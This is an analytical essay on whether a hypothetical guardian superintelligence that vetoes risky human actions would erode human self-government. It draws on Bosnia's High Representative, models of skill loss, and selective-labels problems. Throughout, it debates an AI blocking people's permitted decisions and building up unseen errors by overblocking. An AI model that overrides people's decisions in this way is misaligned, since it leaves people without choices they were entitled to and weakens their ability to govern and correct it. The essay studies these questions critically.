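Christian Schwarz-Schilling, a German politician, replaced Ashdown in early 2006 and decided to use the powers as little as possible. He gave three reasons in *Bosnia Run by the Bosnians*, written a year later. Extensive use of the powers would prolong a "damaging culture of dependency" and prevent Bosnians from reaching a political consensus of their own. The international presence was so heavy that nobody could tell which institutions would work without it. The European Union, which Bosnia hoped to join, would accept certain laws only if elected bodies had passed them.

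The second reason would also apply to a guardian. If it always stopped risky projects, it would rarely see how well people managed them, and it might treat that lack of evidence as a reason to keep stopping them. Schwarz-Schilling responded to this problem by intervening less and watching what happened.

Schwarz-Schilling called the results mixed. The economy was growing steadily, the country had joined a regional free trade agreement, and parties were forming coalitions without international help. But in the October 2006 election campaign, party leaders had returned to some of the least constructive positions in a decade. He still believed in leaving decisions to Bosnians, but he now thought the change would take longer and the office should keep the powers in reserve. He also announced he would leave in June 2007.

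His experiment lasted a year, which is too short for politicians to recover habits they might have lost over eight. In June 2006 the Peace Implementation Council also announced that it planned to close the office within a year, then changed its mind eight months later. Szewczyk argues in the EUISS paper that much of the deadlock followed the announcement of the planned closure, because each side put off concessions until it knew what would replace the office. So politicians may have stopped compromising because they were out of practice, because they were waiting for the overseers to leave, or because a nationalist campaign won votes.

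The deadlock continued after Schwarz-Schilling left. By the end of 2009 the government of Republika Srpska was openly defying the High Representative and threatening a referendum on the Dayton Agreement. Valentin Inzko, who held the post from 2009 to 2021, used the powers sparingly for most of that time. In his last days in office he imposed a ban on genocide denial, and Serb politicians responded by boycotting the state's institutions.

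His successor, Christian Schmidt, another German politician, intervened more often and changed the election law on the night of the October 2022 election. In 2025 a Bosnian court sentenced Milorad Dodik, the president of Republika Srpska, to a year in prison for defying Schmidt's decisions and banned him from political office for six years. By contrast, the mayor of Stolac had resigned on the day he was dismissed in 1998.

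Schmidt announced his resignation in May 2026. His office called it a personal decision, but Daily Sabah's *International envoy for Bosnia quits under reported US pressure* cites claims in the Bosnian media that the United States had pushed him out. In his last report to the UN Security Council, more than 28 years after the Bonn meeting, he said the country was stable but had "an ongoing crisis of institutional functionality and political responsibility" (Aydogan, 2026).

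The overseers then became deadlocked themselves. OHR's *Statement of the Steering Board of the Peace Implementation Council* (2026) appointed Schmidt's American deputy, Louis Crishock, as acting High Representative from 1 July and promised a permanent successor by 14 July. Mondo's *Počinje dvodnevno zasjedanje PIC-a u Sarajevu* reports that European members rejected the Italian diplomat proposed by the United States and Italy, and that the United States refused to support the French diplomat proposed by Germany and France. There was still no permanent High Representative in December. After the steering board met that month, N1's *Acting High Representative Louis Crishock urges Bosnia's leaders to tackle reforms* quoted Crishock as saying he would "fully carry out the mandate" until the members agreed on a successor.

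The office cannot close until Bosnia meets the conditions known as "5+2". Federalna's *Počelo dvodnevno zasjedanje Upravnog odbora PIC-a* (2026) lists these among the country's unfinished business, along with the ownership of former state property, and reports that the European Commission had found key reforms stalled. Bosnian politicians were meanwhile trying to form governments after the 4 October elections, and Republika Srpska's parliament was demanding that the foreign judges leave Bosnia's Constitutional Court.

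### Did the powers cause the paralysis?

Critics of the powers can explain much of this history as dependence. In their view, politicians neither learned to compromise nor faced consequences for refusing, because an outsider made hard decisions for them. Voters had less reason to choose capable leaders, since the High Representative could overrule or dismiss whomever they elected. When he stepped back, the politicians did badly at a job they had seldom had to do. Petritsch and Schwarz-Schilling, who both held the powers, spoke of a culture of dependency. Their view has some credibility because they were criticising a system they ran, but they also had a motive for blaming dependence, since it explained why their own interventions had not produced a working state.

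In the EUISS paper, Szewczyk takes the opposite view. He thinks the war and the constitution caused the paralysis, and the High Representative's powers kept it from destroying the country. The constitution came out of a war that nobody had won, and it gave each group a veto so that none could dominate the others. This helped keep the peace but also made it easy to block any change. The High Representative's decisions were a "release valve" that let the state continue when its own institutions could not agree. Szewczyk finds some kinds of decision hard to justify, especially economic ones, but he judges the use of the powers legitimate overall and compares the office to a constitutional court.

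The order of events supports him on one important point. Bosnia's institutions were already deadlocked in 1996 and 1997, before the Bonn powers let the High Representative impose laws and dismiss officials, so those powers cannot have caused the original deadlock. Countries that divide power between language or religious groups can also become deadlocked without an overseer. After the 2010 election, Belgium's parties, split between Dutch and French speakers, took 541 days to form a government.

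But the powers could have prolonged a paralysis they did not cause. If the office kept the state going whenever the parties failed to agree, it also spared them the consequences of failing. Szewczyk's release valve may therefore have prevented both a collapse and the pressure that might have forced the parties to change the constitution. Some loss of political practice was worth accepting if the likely alternative was another war, but it may not have been if the alternative was a few years of bad government followed by a compromise.

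Both accounts predict that Bosnian politics would deteriorate when the overseers held back, so the retreat after 2005 does not settle the matter. If lack of practice was the main problem, though, politicians should later have improved as they made more decisions for themselves. Twenty years later, Schmidt still found the institutions in crisis, which seems to favour Szewczyk. But the office never closed and could still impose a law at any time, so politicians never had to govern on the assumption that nobody would rescue them.

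Surveys show that many Bosnians did not regard the powers as an imposition. Szewczyk cites a 2009 poll in which 60 per cent of Bosniaks and 59 per cent of Croats considered the office necessary, while 63 per cent of Serbs disagreed. These answers may reflect fear of the other groups as much as opinions about self-government. But they suggest that a guardian AI could not rely on public complaints to learn that people were losing practice in self-government, since people who benefit from an overseer may see no reason to complain.

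### From judges and envoys to a guardian

The High Representatives were fallible people who answered to foreign governments. In October 1998 Westendorp removed Dragan Čavić from Republika Srpska's parliament. Knaus and Martin say he was removed for inciting violence against peacekeepers, while Szewczyk says it was for warning that NATO air strikes on Yugoslavia would undermine the Dayton Agreement. Nine months later the office lifted the ban, and Čavić later became president of Republika Srpska. A superintelligence should make fewer mistakes of this kind and would have no foreign ministries to please. Its defenders can fairly discount the harm that came from bad judgement, secrecy and bureaucratic self-interest, but not the Alliance's behaviour, because those parties wanted the office to decide for them even though they knew how it worked.

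A more important difference is that many of the interventions in Bosnia imposed measures rather than blocking them. When the High Representative imposed a law, the parties got a reform without voting for it. A guardian's veto can only stop measures, so parties cannot use it to obtain unpopular reforms. They might instead pass a popular but reckless measure, expecting the guardian to stop it, as Thayer's legislators left their mistakes for the judges to correct. They could then take credit with the voters and let the guardian take the blame.

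Some interventions in Bosnia were much closer to blocks. In November 2000 the office removed a newly appointed chief inspector of the financial police, and in 2009 it repealed a declaration by Republika Srpska's parliament that the central state had stolen 63 of the entity's powers. Szewczyk sorted the decisions by subject, so his figures don't show how many were like this. Courts are the better comparison for blocking, but they do it rarely and let parliament try again. Neither case shows what happens to a capable government when an outsider frequently blocks its decisions but imposes none of its own.

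The overseers in Bosnia also intervened in a much wider range of matters than a guardian would. A guardian would leave most of their 895 decisions to the Bosnians, because matters such as flags, taxes and the careers of mayors do not threaten civilisation. The two cases become more alike only if the guardian's low threshold for intervening leads it to veto ordinary government decisions.

Bosnia may also be a case of people never acquiring a skill rather than losing one. The country held its first multi-party elections in 1990 and was at war by 1992, so its politicians had little experience of democratic government when the High Representative received his powers. A parliament that had governed for two centuries before a guardian arrived would start with habits that Bosnia's never had time to form. But its members would eventually retire, and their successors would have to learn to govern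 under the veto.

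## When lost practice cannot be recovered

An official who ran large projects until five years ago will probably recover the skill soon after being allowed to run one again, but an official who has never met anyone who ran such a project may need much longer. The objection's fourth premise is that frequent vetoes could leave a whole society permanently in the second official's position. Without this premise, even losses that grow as steeply as *kn*² could be temporary, because the guardian could undo them by intervening less.

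### Four ways to be out of practice

The mildest loss is being out of practice. In the 1880s the German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus memorised lists of nonsense syllables and later timed himself relearning them. Even after a month, he needed about a fifth less time than he had at first. People trained in resuscitation also lose much of their skill within months, but a short refresher usually restores it. Governing is far more complicated than either task, but people who have done it before probably keep more of the ability than they show when they first return to it.

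Once the officials with experience of self-government have retired or died, their successors have nobody to show them what to do. They still have the laws, minutes and manuals, but these leave out much of what those officials knew, such as which objections to take seriously.

Institutions can disappear too. A biosafety agency has a budget, legal powers, laboratories and a record of dealing fairly with villages, and ten retired inspectors could not replace it. A government that closed its agency because the guardian was doing the same job could reopen it by passing a law, but the agency would need years to regain the villagers' trust. Ritchie (2023) argues in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* that states that wanted to make disarmament as irreversible as possible would have to unravel the materials, skills, meanings and institutions that sustain nuclear weapons. If he is right, a society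 that lost its experienced people but kept its institutions would still have something to rebuild from.

People may also stop wanting to make their own decisions. Lifting the vetoes would then achieve little, because people would ask the guardian to resume them. It is hard to persuade anyone that this is a loss, since those affected would not miss what they had given up.

Yao (2026), in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, describes such losses as *capacity dissolution*, in which people keep receiving good work from AI systems but lose the ability to explain, challenge or repair it. Yao assumes that the AI performs every task flawlessly and has no authority to choose the goals. The loss is easy to overlook because the essays, reports and decisions look better than before, and it accumulates because "each successful delegation can remove another occasion for learning how to govern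 delegation." By the time somebody needs to refuse or correct the system, the organisation may have arranged its work on the assumption that nobody will.

Yao writes about people who hand work over, whereas a guardian stops people from doing work they want to do. When a guardian blocks a mosquito release, the officials might notice the damage sooner because no polished result hides it. Yao also offers a conceptual argument with no measurements, and doesn't claim that the loss is permanent.

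### A model with a point of no return

A simple model shows how the loss could become permanent. It is an illustration, not an estimate. Let *K* be a society's practised ability to govern itself, which changes each year by

*a*(1 − *v*)*K*²/(1 + *K*²) − *δK*

Here *v* is the share of decisions the guardian blocks, *a* is the fastest rate at which people can learn, and *δ* is the share of their ability that they forget each year. The scale for ability, *K*, is arbitrary and is set so that people learn at half the maximum rate when *K* = 1. The squared term represents the assumption that people learn from others who can already do the job. When such people are scarce, halving *K* cuts learning to about a quarter of its previous rate but only halves forgetting.

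Practice holds steady when learning equals forgetting. If *r* stands for *a*(1 − *v*)/*δ*, this happens at

*K* = (*r* ± √(*r*² − 4))/2

which has a solution only if *r* is at least 2. Suppose *a* is four times *δ*. Practice can then survive as long as the guardian blocks no more than half of all decisions. With no blocks, the two solutions are 3.73 and 0.27. A society above 0.27 climbs back to 3.73, but one below 0.27 goes on forgetting faster than it learns until nothing is left. The table assumes that people forget 10 per cent a year and start at 3.73.

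| Share of decisions blocked | Level at which practice settles | Years until lifting every block is too late |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.73 | Never |
| 25% | 2.62 | Never |
| 49% | 1.22 | Never |
| 51% | 0 | About 300 |
| 60% | 0 | 82 |
| 80% | 0 | 39 |
| 100% | 0 | 26 |

With blocks at 60 per cent, people lose half their practice in the first 15 years. The decline then slows, and from the 41st year to the 82nd *K* falls by an almost constant 0.018 a year. A guardian that watched only the speed of the decline would see nothing unusual as the society passed the point of no return. If it lifted every block in year 80, practice would return to half its original level in about 33 years, but if it waited until year 83, practice would never return. Cutting the blocks from 60 to 40 per cent would allow practice to recover only if the guardian did so by about year 67, because a society that still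 faces some blocks needs more remaining practice to recover.

### A model in which practice always returns

If the learning term is instead *a*(1 − *v*), people learn from their own decisions whether or not anyone around them has experience. Practice then settles at 4(1 − *v*), which is 1.6 when the guardian blocks 60 per cent of decisions. Even if the guardian blocked everything for centuries and practice fell to zero, people would regain half of what they had lost within 7 years after the guardian withdrew, and 90 per cent within 23. The vetoes would still do harm while they lasted, but the guardian could fairly call that harm reversible.

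Showing that people learn from one another is not enough for the objector to reject this version. Suppose that learning depends on *K*/(1 + *K*) instead of the squared term. Learning and forgetting then shrink at nearly the same rate when skilled people are scarce, and a few skilled people can train others as soon as the vetoes end. A point of no return requires learning to fall faster than the number of skilled people. That could happen in government, because a new minister learns the job from experienced civil servants, opponents, judges and reporters, and may learn little if any one of these groups has lost its skill.

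The squared version implies that practice can never grow from zero, but then nobody would ever have learned to govern. People must be able to learn something from scratch. Suppose all practice has gone and the guardian lifts every block. If people can learn from scratch at less than about 1.6 per cent of the maximum rate, they stay trapped near zero. At 2 per cent, they get back to half the original level in about 118 years. At 10 per cent, it takes 22 years. So whether the loss counts as irreversible depends largely on how fast people can learn to govern when nobody is left to teach them.

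### Building the bomb from a description

Nuclear weapons design provides some evidence about learning a skill without teachers. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues that designing a bomb depends on tacit knowledge, the skills and judgement that people cannot fully write down. If designers stopped work and trained no successors, nuclear weapons would in an important sense be uninvented. A version of the article in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* suggests that a gap of about two generations might be enough.

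The physicists who founded the Los Alamos laboratory, where the United States built the first atomic bombs, expected the design to be easy. The first plans, in 1942, provided for six theoretical physicists, twelve experimentalists and their assistants. Less than three years later, the technical staff numbered about 3,000. They had to work out how to mould explosives without cracks or bubbles, shape plutonium, and set off an explosive shell at every point almost simultaneously, none of which they could deduce from the physics they already knew.

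In 1945 the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American atomic bomb design. According to Mackenzie and Spinardi in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, Soviet scientists set out to copy it and took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to invent it. British scientists also took longer than the original project, although several had worked on it. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the value of tacit knowledge, because Soviet engineers also had to produce plutonium in a country devastated by war.

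These cases support the objector less than they seem to. They show that a full description cannot replace experienced colleagues, but the Soviet and British teams still succeeded within a few years. MacKenzie accepts that a lost skill can be recovered, and cites archaeologists who believe they have relearned how Stone Age people chipped flint. He claims that relearning a skill after its last practitioners have died may be no easier than learning it was originally. A bomb takes several years to develop with a government's full support, while parliaments, independent courts and professional civil services took centuries. But people rebuilding these institutions would know that they can work and roughly what they look like, which the inventors did not. MacKenzie similarly concedes that newcomers to bomb-making can learn from past programmes how hard the task is, and can borrow skills from related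 fields.

### What happened in Tasmania

The best-known argument that a society can lose skills for thousands of years concerns the Aboriginal people of Tasmania, whom rising seas cut off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, argues that the Tasmanians probably lost the ability to make bone tools, cold-weather clothing and fishing spears, among other things. Seven thousand years ago, people at one site left three stone tools for every bone tool. Three thousand years later the ratio was fifteen to one, and bone tools disappeared soon afterwards.

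Henrich explains these losses with a model of imperfect copying. Everybody tries to imitate the most skilled person and usually does somewhat worse, but now and then a learner does better. The more learners there are, the more likely it is that one of them will surpass the model. The average skill changes in each generation by

−*α* + *β*(0.577 + ln *N*)

where *α* measures how far learners typically fall short, *β* measures how widely their results vary, and *N* is the number of learners. Skill improves only if *N* is greater than *e* raised to the power (*α*/*β* − 0.577). If *α* is eight times *β*, for example, the threshold is about 1,700 learners. A drop from 4,000 to 1,000 would turn slow improvement into slow loss. Simple skills, with a smaller *α*, would survive the same drop. Henrich thinks individuals may have reinvented the lost skills many times, but too few people were there to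 keep them going.

Tasmania is relevant to the objection because a guardian's vetoes would reduce the number of people who had carried out a large decision and could show others how, even though they would not reduce the population. In Henrich's equation, however, the rate at which skill changes depends on the number of learners, not on how much skill remains. If that number grew again, people would start improving from whatever level they had reached. His model therefore predicts that the loss lasts only while the number of learners stays small, but the objection depends on a loss that continues after the vetoes end.

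Henrich also reports a partial recovery. The people of the Banks Islands in the Pacific forgot how to build canoes and went without them for a time. By the mid-nineteenth century, people on the largest island had gradually begun building them again, but the new canoes were crude and could not travel beyond the local islands.

Archaeologists dispute whether Tasmania suffered such a decline at all. Vaesen, Collard and colleagues argue in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016) that bone points are the only artefacts Tasmanians are known to have stopped making. Bone points were easy to make, and Tasmanians continued to make harder things, such as woven baskets and bark canoes. The critics also point out that Henrich's threshold depends on his assumption that everyone copies the best person. If children learn only from a parent, population size does not affect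 skill. A community that loses its experts can also compensate by practising more, which Henrich's model leaves out. People under a guardian would find this harder because its vetoes restrict practice.

Comparisons of many societies have given mixed results. Mark Collard, one of the critics, had earlier found some support for Henrich when he, Ruttle and colleagues studied 40 farming and herding peoples in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (2013). Larger populations had more kinds of tools and more complex ones. But six of the eight studies that Vaesen and colleagues considered adequate tests found no such effect once they allowed for other causes, such as a risky environment.

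An experiment with paper planes suggests that people can make progress with very little help from others. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, participants who saw one earlier person's plane made planes that flew farther over successive generations, improving about as much as people who learned alone. Those who saw two or four people's planes did not improve. This fits the model in which practice always returns. But anyone can throw a paper plane again a minute later, while a health ministry may wait years to learn whether a policy worked and cannot try it without the cooperation of many other people.

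### Countries that governed themselves again

When the guardian blocks 60 per cent of decisions, the model reaches the point of no return after 82 years. Nations have regained self-government after longer than that. Russia, Prussia and Austria finished dividing Poland among themselves in 1795, and it did not become fully independent again until 1918. It elected a parliament within months and adopted a democratic constitution in 1921, although Józef Piłsudski seized power in a coup five years later. India held its first general election in which all adults could vote in 1951 and 1952, after British rule that had lasted nearly two centuries in some regions.

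But Poles and Indians had kept practising self-government. Poles in the Austrian part had sat in a regional parliament since 1861, and some became ministers in Vienna. Indians had worked as judges and civil servants under the British and run provincial governments in the late 1930s. Both peoples also learned by opposing their rulers, since anyone who organises a party, a strike or an illegal newspaper has to make decisions and live with the consequences. In the model's terms, their practice probably never came near zero.

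The Congo had much less to build on when it became independent in June 1960. Belgium had kept Congolese people out of almost all senior posts, and the country had at most a few dozen university graduates. The army mutinied within a week, and the new government soon lost control of much of the country. Inexperience was only one cause, since a rich province also broke away with Belgian support and the Cold War powers intervened. Bosnia is not a clear test either, because its politics remained deadlocked after 2006 but the overseers never left.

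These cases suggest that a nation can recover from very long foreign rule if its people keep running something that matters to them. They are weaker evidence about a guardian that people trust. Few people would organise against such a guardian, so most would lack the practice that Poles and Indians got from resistance. They would still get practice from local government, unless the guardian vetoed local decisions too.

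### Whether the guardian could teach the lost skill

The guardian's defenders can reply that a superintelligence would preserve what good officials know and keep teaching it long after they had died. It could record how they work, question them about decisions they find hard to explain, and store far more than any manual contains. It could then tutor every new minister and run simulated crises for whole cabinets. In the model, this teaching adds learning that doesn't depend on *K*, and adding just 10 per cent of the maximum rate would restore half of all practice in 22 years. If the teaching worked, it would remove the point of no return.

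The experience of American nuclear weapons designers helps show how far simulation can replace practice. Until the United States stopped testing in 1992, they checked their computer programs against real explosions. Designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi that tests almost never matched predictions exactly, and that they considered a prediction within 25 per cent of the actual yield fairly good. Gusterson (2005) describes how the laboratories later tried to use simulations to train a new generation to look after weapons they could not test. The new designers may be just as good as the old ones, but without a test nobody can be sure. A superintelligence could build much better simulations, and in a field such as bomb design or ecology these might teach people nearly everything they need.

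Simulation is less likely to teach officials to answer for their decisions. A minister in an exercise knows that no villager will fall ill and no voter will remember, so she can't learn how she behaves when the consequences are real. Villagers also can't learn from an exercise whether a real ministry keeps its promises. Yao distinguishes between scaffolding, which helps people exercise their own judgement, and replacement, which gives them the result but no occasion to form a judgement. A tutor that asks a minister to defend her plan provides scaffolding, but if a veto always follows, she gets practice in defending plans and none in answering for their results.

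The guardian would also struggle to teach people to want to govern. It could praise self-government and make the lessons enjoyable, but people who took part because the guardian had persuaded them would still be following its lead. The defenders can answer that parents and schools also shape what people want, and that nobody thinks an interest in politics is false because a teacher encouraged it. The difference is that children eventually leave school and can reject what they learned there.

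It would also be too late to teach people self-government once the guardian had failed, because it could no longer teach or protect them.

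## Whether a guardian could count the cumulative cost itself

A superintelligence that can foresee an ecological collapse should also be able to foresee what will happen to a health ministry whose plans it keeps stopping. Its defenders can therefore accept everything the objector says about lost practice and reply that a competent guardian would take this into account. The guardian would notice officials losing experience long before the last capable ones retired, and veto fewer plans.

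### A charge for lost practice

The simplest way to allow for the loss is to add a charge to each block. Let *e* be the harm that one more block does to people's practice, given all the blocks before it. People lose practice whether or not the action was dangerous, so the guardian should block only when

*pL* > (1 − *p*)*c* + *e*

With the earlier figures, allowing the mosquito release has an expected loss of 10*c*. The guardian should block it if *e* is below about 9*c* and allow it if *e* is higher, which may be the case when the guardian has blocked nearly all of the ministry's proposals for ten years.

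A guardian that must know about earlier blocks to judge the harm of the next one no longer reasons about each decision separately. Its defenders have therefore conceded the objector's conclusion that per-decision reasoning underestimates the harm of a block. They have not conceded that people would be better off without a guardian, which the objector's four premises never showed. The remaining questions are whether the guardian could find out the value of *e*, and whether using the right value would change many of its decisions.

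Even an accurate charge can mislead the guardian, because people respond to how they expect it to act in general. In the earlier example with invented figures, the ministry paid for an extra year of fieldwork only if the guardian blocked fewer than one release in three. Suppose the guardian now blocks 40 per cent. If it allows one more release out of several hundred, the ministry's expectations hardly change and nobody does the fieldwork. If it cuts the rate to 30 per cent, the ministry will do the fieldwork for every release. The guardian will discover this gain only through *policy-level evaluation*, judging a whole blocking rule by its total effects.

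The ministry also has to believe that the guardian will keep to the rule. A guardian that promised to block 30 per cent of releases, but made an exception whenever a release looked slightly too risky, would soon be blocking 40 per cent again. To keep its promise, it would sometimes have to allow a release that it would have blocked if it had considered only that release.

### Errors that leave no trace

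Judges who decide on bail have trouble learning from their mistakes. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, point out that a court learns whether a defendant fails to appear only if the judge releases him. Nobody finds out what a jailed defendant would have done, so a judge who jails too many people doesn't see those mistakes.

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls meeting the problem as a student, when he advised a company that made very small loans. If a computer model would have refused a loan that the company's loan officers had granted, he could check whether the borrower had repaid. If the model would have granted a loan that the officers had refused, there was no repayment record to check. These refused applications formed an "ambiguous set", and the larger it was, the less anyone could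 tell about whether the model was better than the loan officers.

He adds that the two kinds of error hurt different people. A borrower who defaults costs the lender money, whereas a wrongful refusal mostly harms the applicant and never shows up in the data. A guardian's errors are similar. If it lets a fatal action through, everybody finds out, but if it stops a harmless mosquito release, the villages bear the loss and its records show no mistake. Critics who wanted a more lenient threshold would need to know how the blocked actions would have turned out, so the more the guardian blocked, the less evidence they would have.

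Researchers have partial remedies for missing outcomes, but these depend on having several decision-makers. Lakkaraju and colleagues use differences in leniency between judges, since lenient judges release some people whom stricter judges would have jailed. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* proposes filling in some of the missing outcomes where experts consistently agree. A single guardian for the whole world could not be compared with a more lenient one, and its agreement with itself would not be evidence that it was right. Human scientists could offer second opinions, but a guardian that already thinks its forecasts are much better than theirs would have little reason to change its mind.

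*Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) describes a danger in an AI system where one component decides which proposed actions another may carry out. The deciding component learns only from the actions it allows, so if it wrongly rates a proposal as worthless, it gets no outcome that would correct the rating, and the mistake can last indefinitely. The suggested remedy is to carry out a random sample of the rejected proposals, at a rate that doesn't depend on their ratings.

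### Trials and simulations

A guardian could use the same remedy, but it would learn very little about danger. Suppose it allows a random one in a hundred of the 100,000 actions it would otherwise have blocked. If the true risk of catastrophe from each action is one in 100,000, those 1,000 actions carry an expected loss of 10,000*c*, and the chance that all of them pass safely is 99.0 per cent. If the risk is only one in a million, that chance is 99.9 per cent. The guardian would therefore learn almost nothing about which estimate was right from seeing all 1,000 pass safely.

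The guardian would learn much more about ordinary results from the same trials. After 1,000 actions, it would know how often releases reduced malaria, how often they failed, and whether officials handled later ones better. It could improve its estimates of *c* and *e* even though it could not check *p*.

Choosing the trials carefully would help. In *Hidden Tails*, Mansouri (2026) took loans with known repayment histories, hid some of the outcomes, and then revealed a few of them. Revealing about 16 per cent of the hidden outcomes, chosen for how much uncertainty each would remove, eliminated a median of 61 per cent of the uncertainty about the worst prediction errors. Revealing the same number at random eliminated 16 per cent. Mansouri also shows that even unlimited data can fail to reduce the uncertainty if they come from the same selective process. Suppose outcomes are visible for a quarter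 of cases, and half of those are "yes". Always predicting "yes" and always predicting "no" then look equally good, but either could be far better, depending on the hidden cases.

Mansouri can draw conclusions about the hidden cases only by assuming a limit on how much their odds differ from those of similar visible cases. Suppose the guardian knows that one in a million of the actions it permits is catastrophic, and assumes that the odds for similar actions it blocks are at most ten times higher or lower. The risk of a blocked action could then be anywhere from one in ten million to one in 100,000. The guardian's threshold of one in a million falls inside that range, so even with this fairly strong assumption it could not tell whether to block.

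A superintelligence might avoid risky trials by simulating the blocked actions. This could work well for biological and physical dangers, because the AI could test its simulations against contained experiments. People would still find it hard to check the results. Medicine has a similar problem. If doctors withdraw life support from a patient in a coma after severe brain damage because they expect no recovery, nobody can find out whether they were right. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) evaluates predictions against real outcomes where these are certain, and otherwise against experts' guesses about what would have happened. A guardian's guesses would be better than the doctors', but its subjects would have no independent way to tell how much better.

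Simulating people's self-government is harder than simulating mosquitoes, because the guardian's rule changes how people behave. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies decision-makers who see outcomes only for the people they accept, and whose policies affect what people do next. Officials who expect a block prepare their proposals less carefully. The guardian might correctly judge those proposals to be risky and then wrongly conclude that the officials could never have done better. It would have to estimate how the officials would behave under a more lenient rule, but records made under a strict rule contain little evidence of this.

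In one respect, lost practice is easier to study than catastrophe. It builds up slowly, and one badly run ministry does not end civilisation, so the guardian can learn by trial and error. It could block less in some countries than in others for several decades and compare how well their governments handled floods, budgets and epidemics. That would be far better evidence than Schwarz-Schilling's single year of restraint in Bosnia. But a dangerous release in a country where the guardian blocks less would also threaten the countries where it blocks more. And if the worst damage appears only after a generation of officials has retired, the experiment would have to run even longer. Some countries might lose too much practice to recover on their own before the guardian discovered where that limit lies, although the others could then send people to teach them.

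### How large the erosion would have to be

In the example with 100,000 blocks, the guardian prevents an expected loss of *L* and mistakenly does about 0.1*L* of harm, for a net gain of 0.9*L*. For the blocks to do more harm than good, the total erosion of people's practice would have to be at least nine-tenths as bad as the catastrophe.

That figure is somewhat too high if the catastrophe would be final. Civilisation can end only once, and it has a 37 per cent chance of surviving all 100,000 actions, so allowing them carries an expected loss of 0.63*L*. Subtracting the 0.1*L* of harm from mistaken blocks leaves a net gain from blocking of about 0.53*L*. If the guardian could only make all the blocks or none, it would still be right to make them all, even if they were certain to destroy a third of everything of value.

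The objector has a better case when the guardian can choose to make only some of the blocks. The table starts from the simpler figure of 0.9*L* and gives the total erosion above which the guardian should change course.

| Situation | Erosion needed | What the guardian should then do |
|---|---|---|
| It must make all 100,000 blocks or none | 0.9*L* | Make none |
| Erosion grows with the square of the number of blocks | 0.45*L* | Stop before the last block |
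| All the erosion comes with the 60,001st block | 0.36*L* | Stop at 60,000 |
| All the erosion comes with the 99,001st block | 0.009*L* | Stop at 99,000 |
| All or none, but each action has a risk of only 1.1 in a million | 0.01*L* | Make none |

When the erosion comes all at once, the guardian need only compare it with the benefit of the blocks it would give up. Stopping at 99,000 means giving up 1,000 blocks with a net benefit of 9*c* each, so an erosion of less than a hundredth of *L* is enough to justify stopping. The last row shows that blocks just above the threshold are also easy to outweigh, because each does barely more good than harm even before anyone counts lost practice. In this example, the objector's argument is therefore weak against having a guardian at all, but much stronger against the blocks that do the least good or come closest to a point of no return.

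### A catastrophe that leaves everyone alive

An objector who wants to reach 0.9*L* could argue that permanently losing self-governance would itself be an existential catastrophe. Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord both define the term broadly enough to allow this, since their definitions include a permanent loss of potential as well as extinction.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to a future in which AI gradually replaces people in the economy, culture and government. People permanently lose their influence over the systems they live under, without any machine seizing power. Kulveit and colleagues call this an existential catastrophe. They think people's inability to direct resources towards ends they choose would be an enormous loss of potential, even if living standards never fell below today's.

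Much of the harm they describe, however, comes from systems that drift away from what people want, until some people may be unable to afford food. The objection to the guardian assumes that it stays aligned, so the people under it would presumably be well fed, healthy and safe. One existential catastrophe can also be worse than another.

Experts have struggled to put political and physical disasters on one scale. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate possible harms from AI. The top level of severity included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, and "Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in". Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that these may not be equivalent, and that lock-in might be closer to more than 100 million deaths. If *L* is the death of eight billion people, a million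 deaths come to about 0.0001*L* and 100 million to about 0.01*L*, both far below 0.9*L*. But these figures are the lower limits of a category in a survey about the next five years, not estimates of a permanent loss. They differ by a factor of 100, which shows how uncertain such comparisons are.

The guardian's defenders reply more directly that extinction ends self-government too, along with all future friendship, art, knowledge and pleasure. The loss of self-government alone must therefore be smaller, provided the other things are worth anything. To reach 0.9*L*, the objector has to claim that a long and happy life under a guardian has only a tenth of the value of the same life in a self-governing society, which few people would accept.

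The reply works much less well against disasters that people survive. If 15 per cent of humanity died, enough to meet Bostrom's definition of devastation, the survivors would still run their own affairs and might recover within a century or two. A permanent loss of self-government would affect every later generation. Counting future people therefore strengthens the objector's case here, although it strengthens the guardian's when the guardian is preventing extinction. A guardian that took lost practice seriously would need a considerably higher threshold for recoverable disasters than for unrecoverable ones.

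### When both choices may be irreversible

Economists have a precise account of why an irreversible choice calls for extra caution. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied decisions about developing natural areas. Suppose the owner of a forest can clear it for farming now or decide later, and that clearing it is final. If she will know more about the forest's value later, keeping it lets her choose the better use at that time. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the model, in which the value of keeping the choice open comes to

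E[max(*D*, *V*)] − max(E[*D*], E[*V*])

Here *D* is the later benefit of developing the land, *V* is the later benefit of preserving it, and E is the average over everything that might turn out to be true. The result is never negative, and it doesn't depend on the owner disliking risk.

OECD's *Quasi-option value* illustrates this with invented payoffs. Clearing the forest later is worth 140 in either case. Preserving it is worth 320 in total if the forest turns out to be valuable and 60 if it turns out to be less valuable, and the two outcomes are equally likely. An owner who keeps the forest now but has to fix her later plan in advance should choose to preserve it, for an average of 190. An owner who can wait to learn the forest's value before deciding gets 320 or 140, for an average of 230, so the freedom to decide later is worth 40.

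The guardian's defenders can describe a block as a form of waiting, since people can release the mosquitoes next year but could not recall them. The example supports only temporary blocks, because committing to preserve the forest forever is worth less than waiting. The benefit of waiting comes entirely from learning. If nothing can resolve the ignorance, the OECD writes, "then there is nothing to be gained by delay." A block that stops people from gathering evidence about an action can therefore remove much of the reason for waiting, unless the guardian learns about the action in another way.

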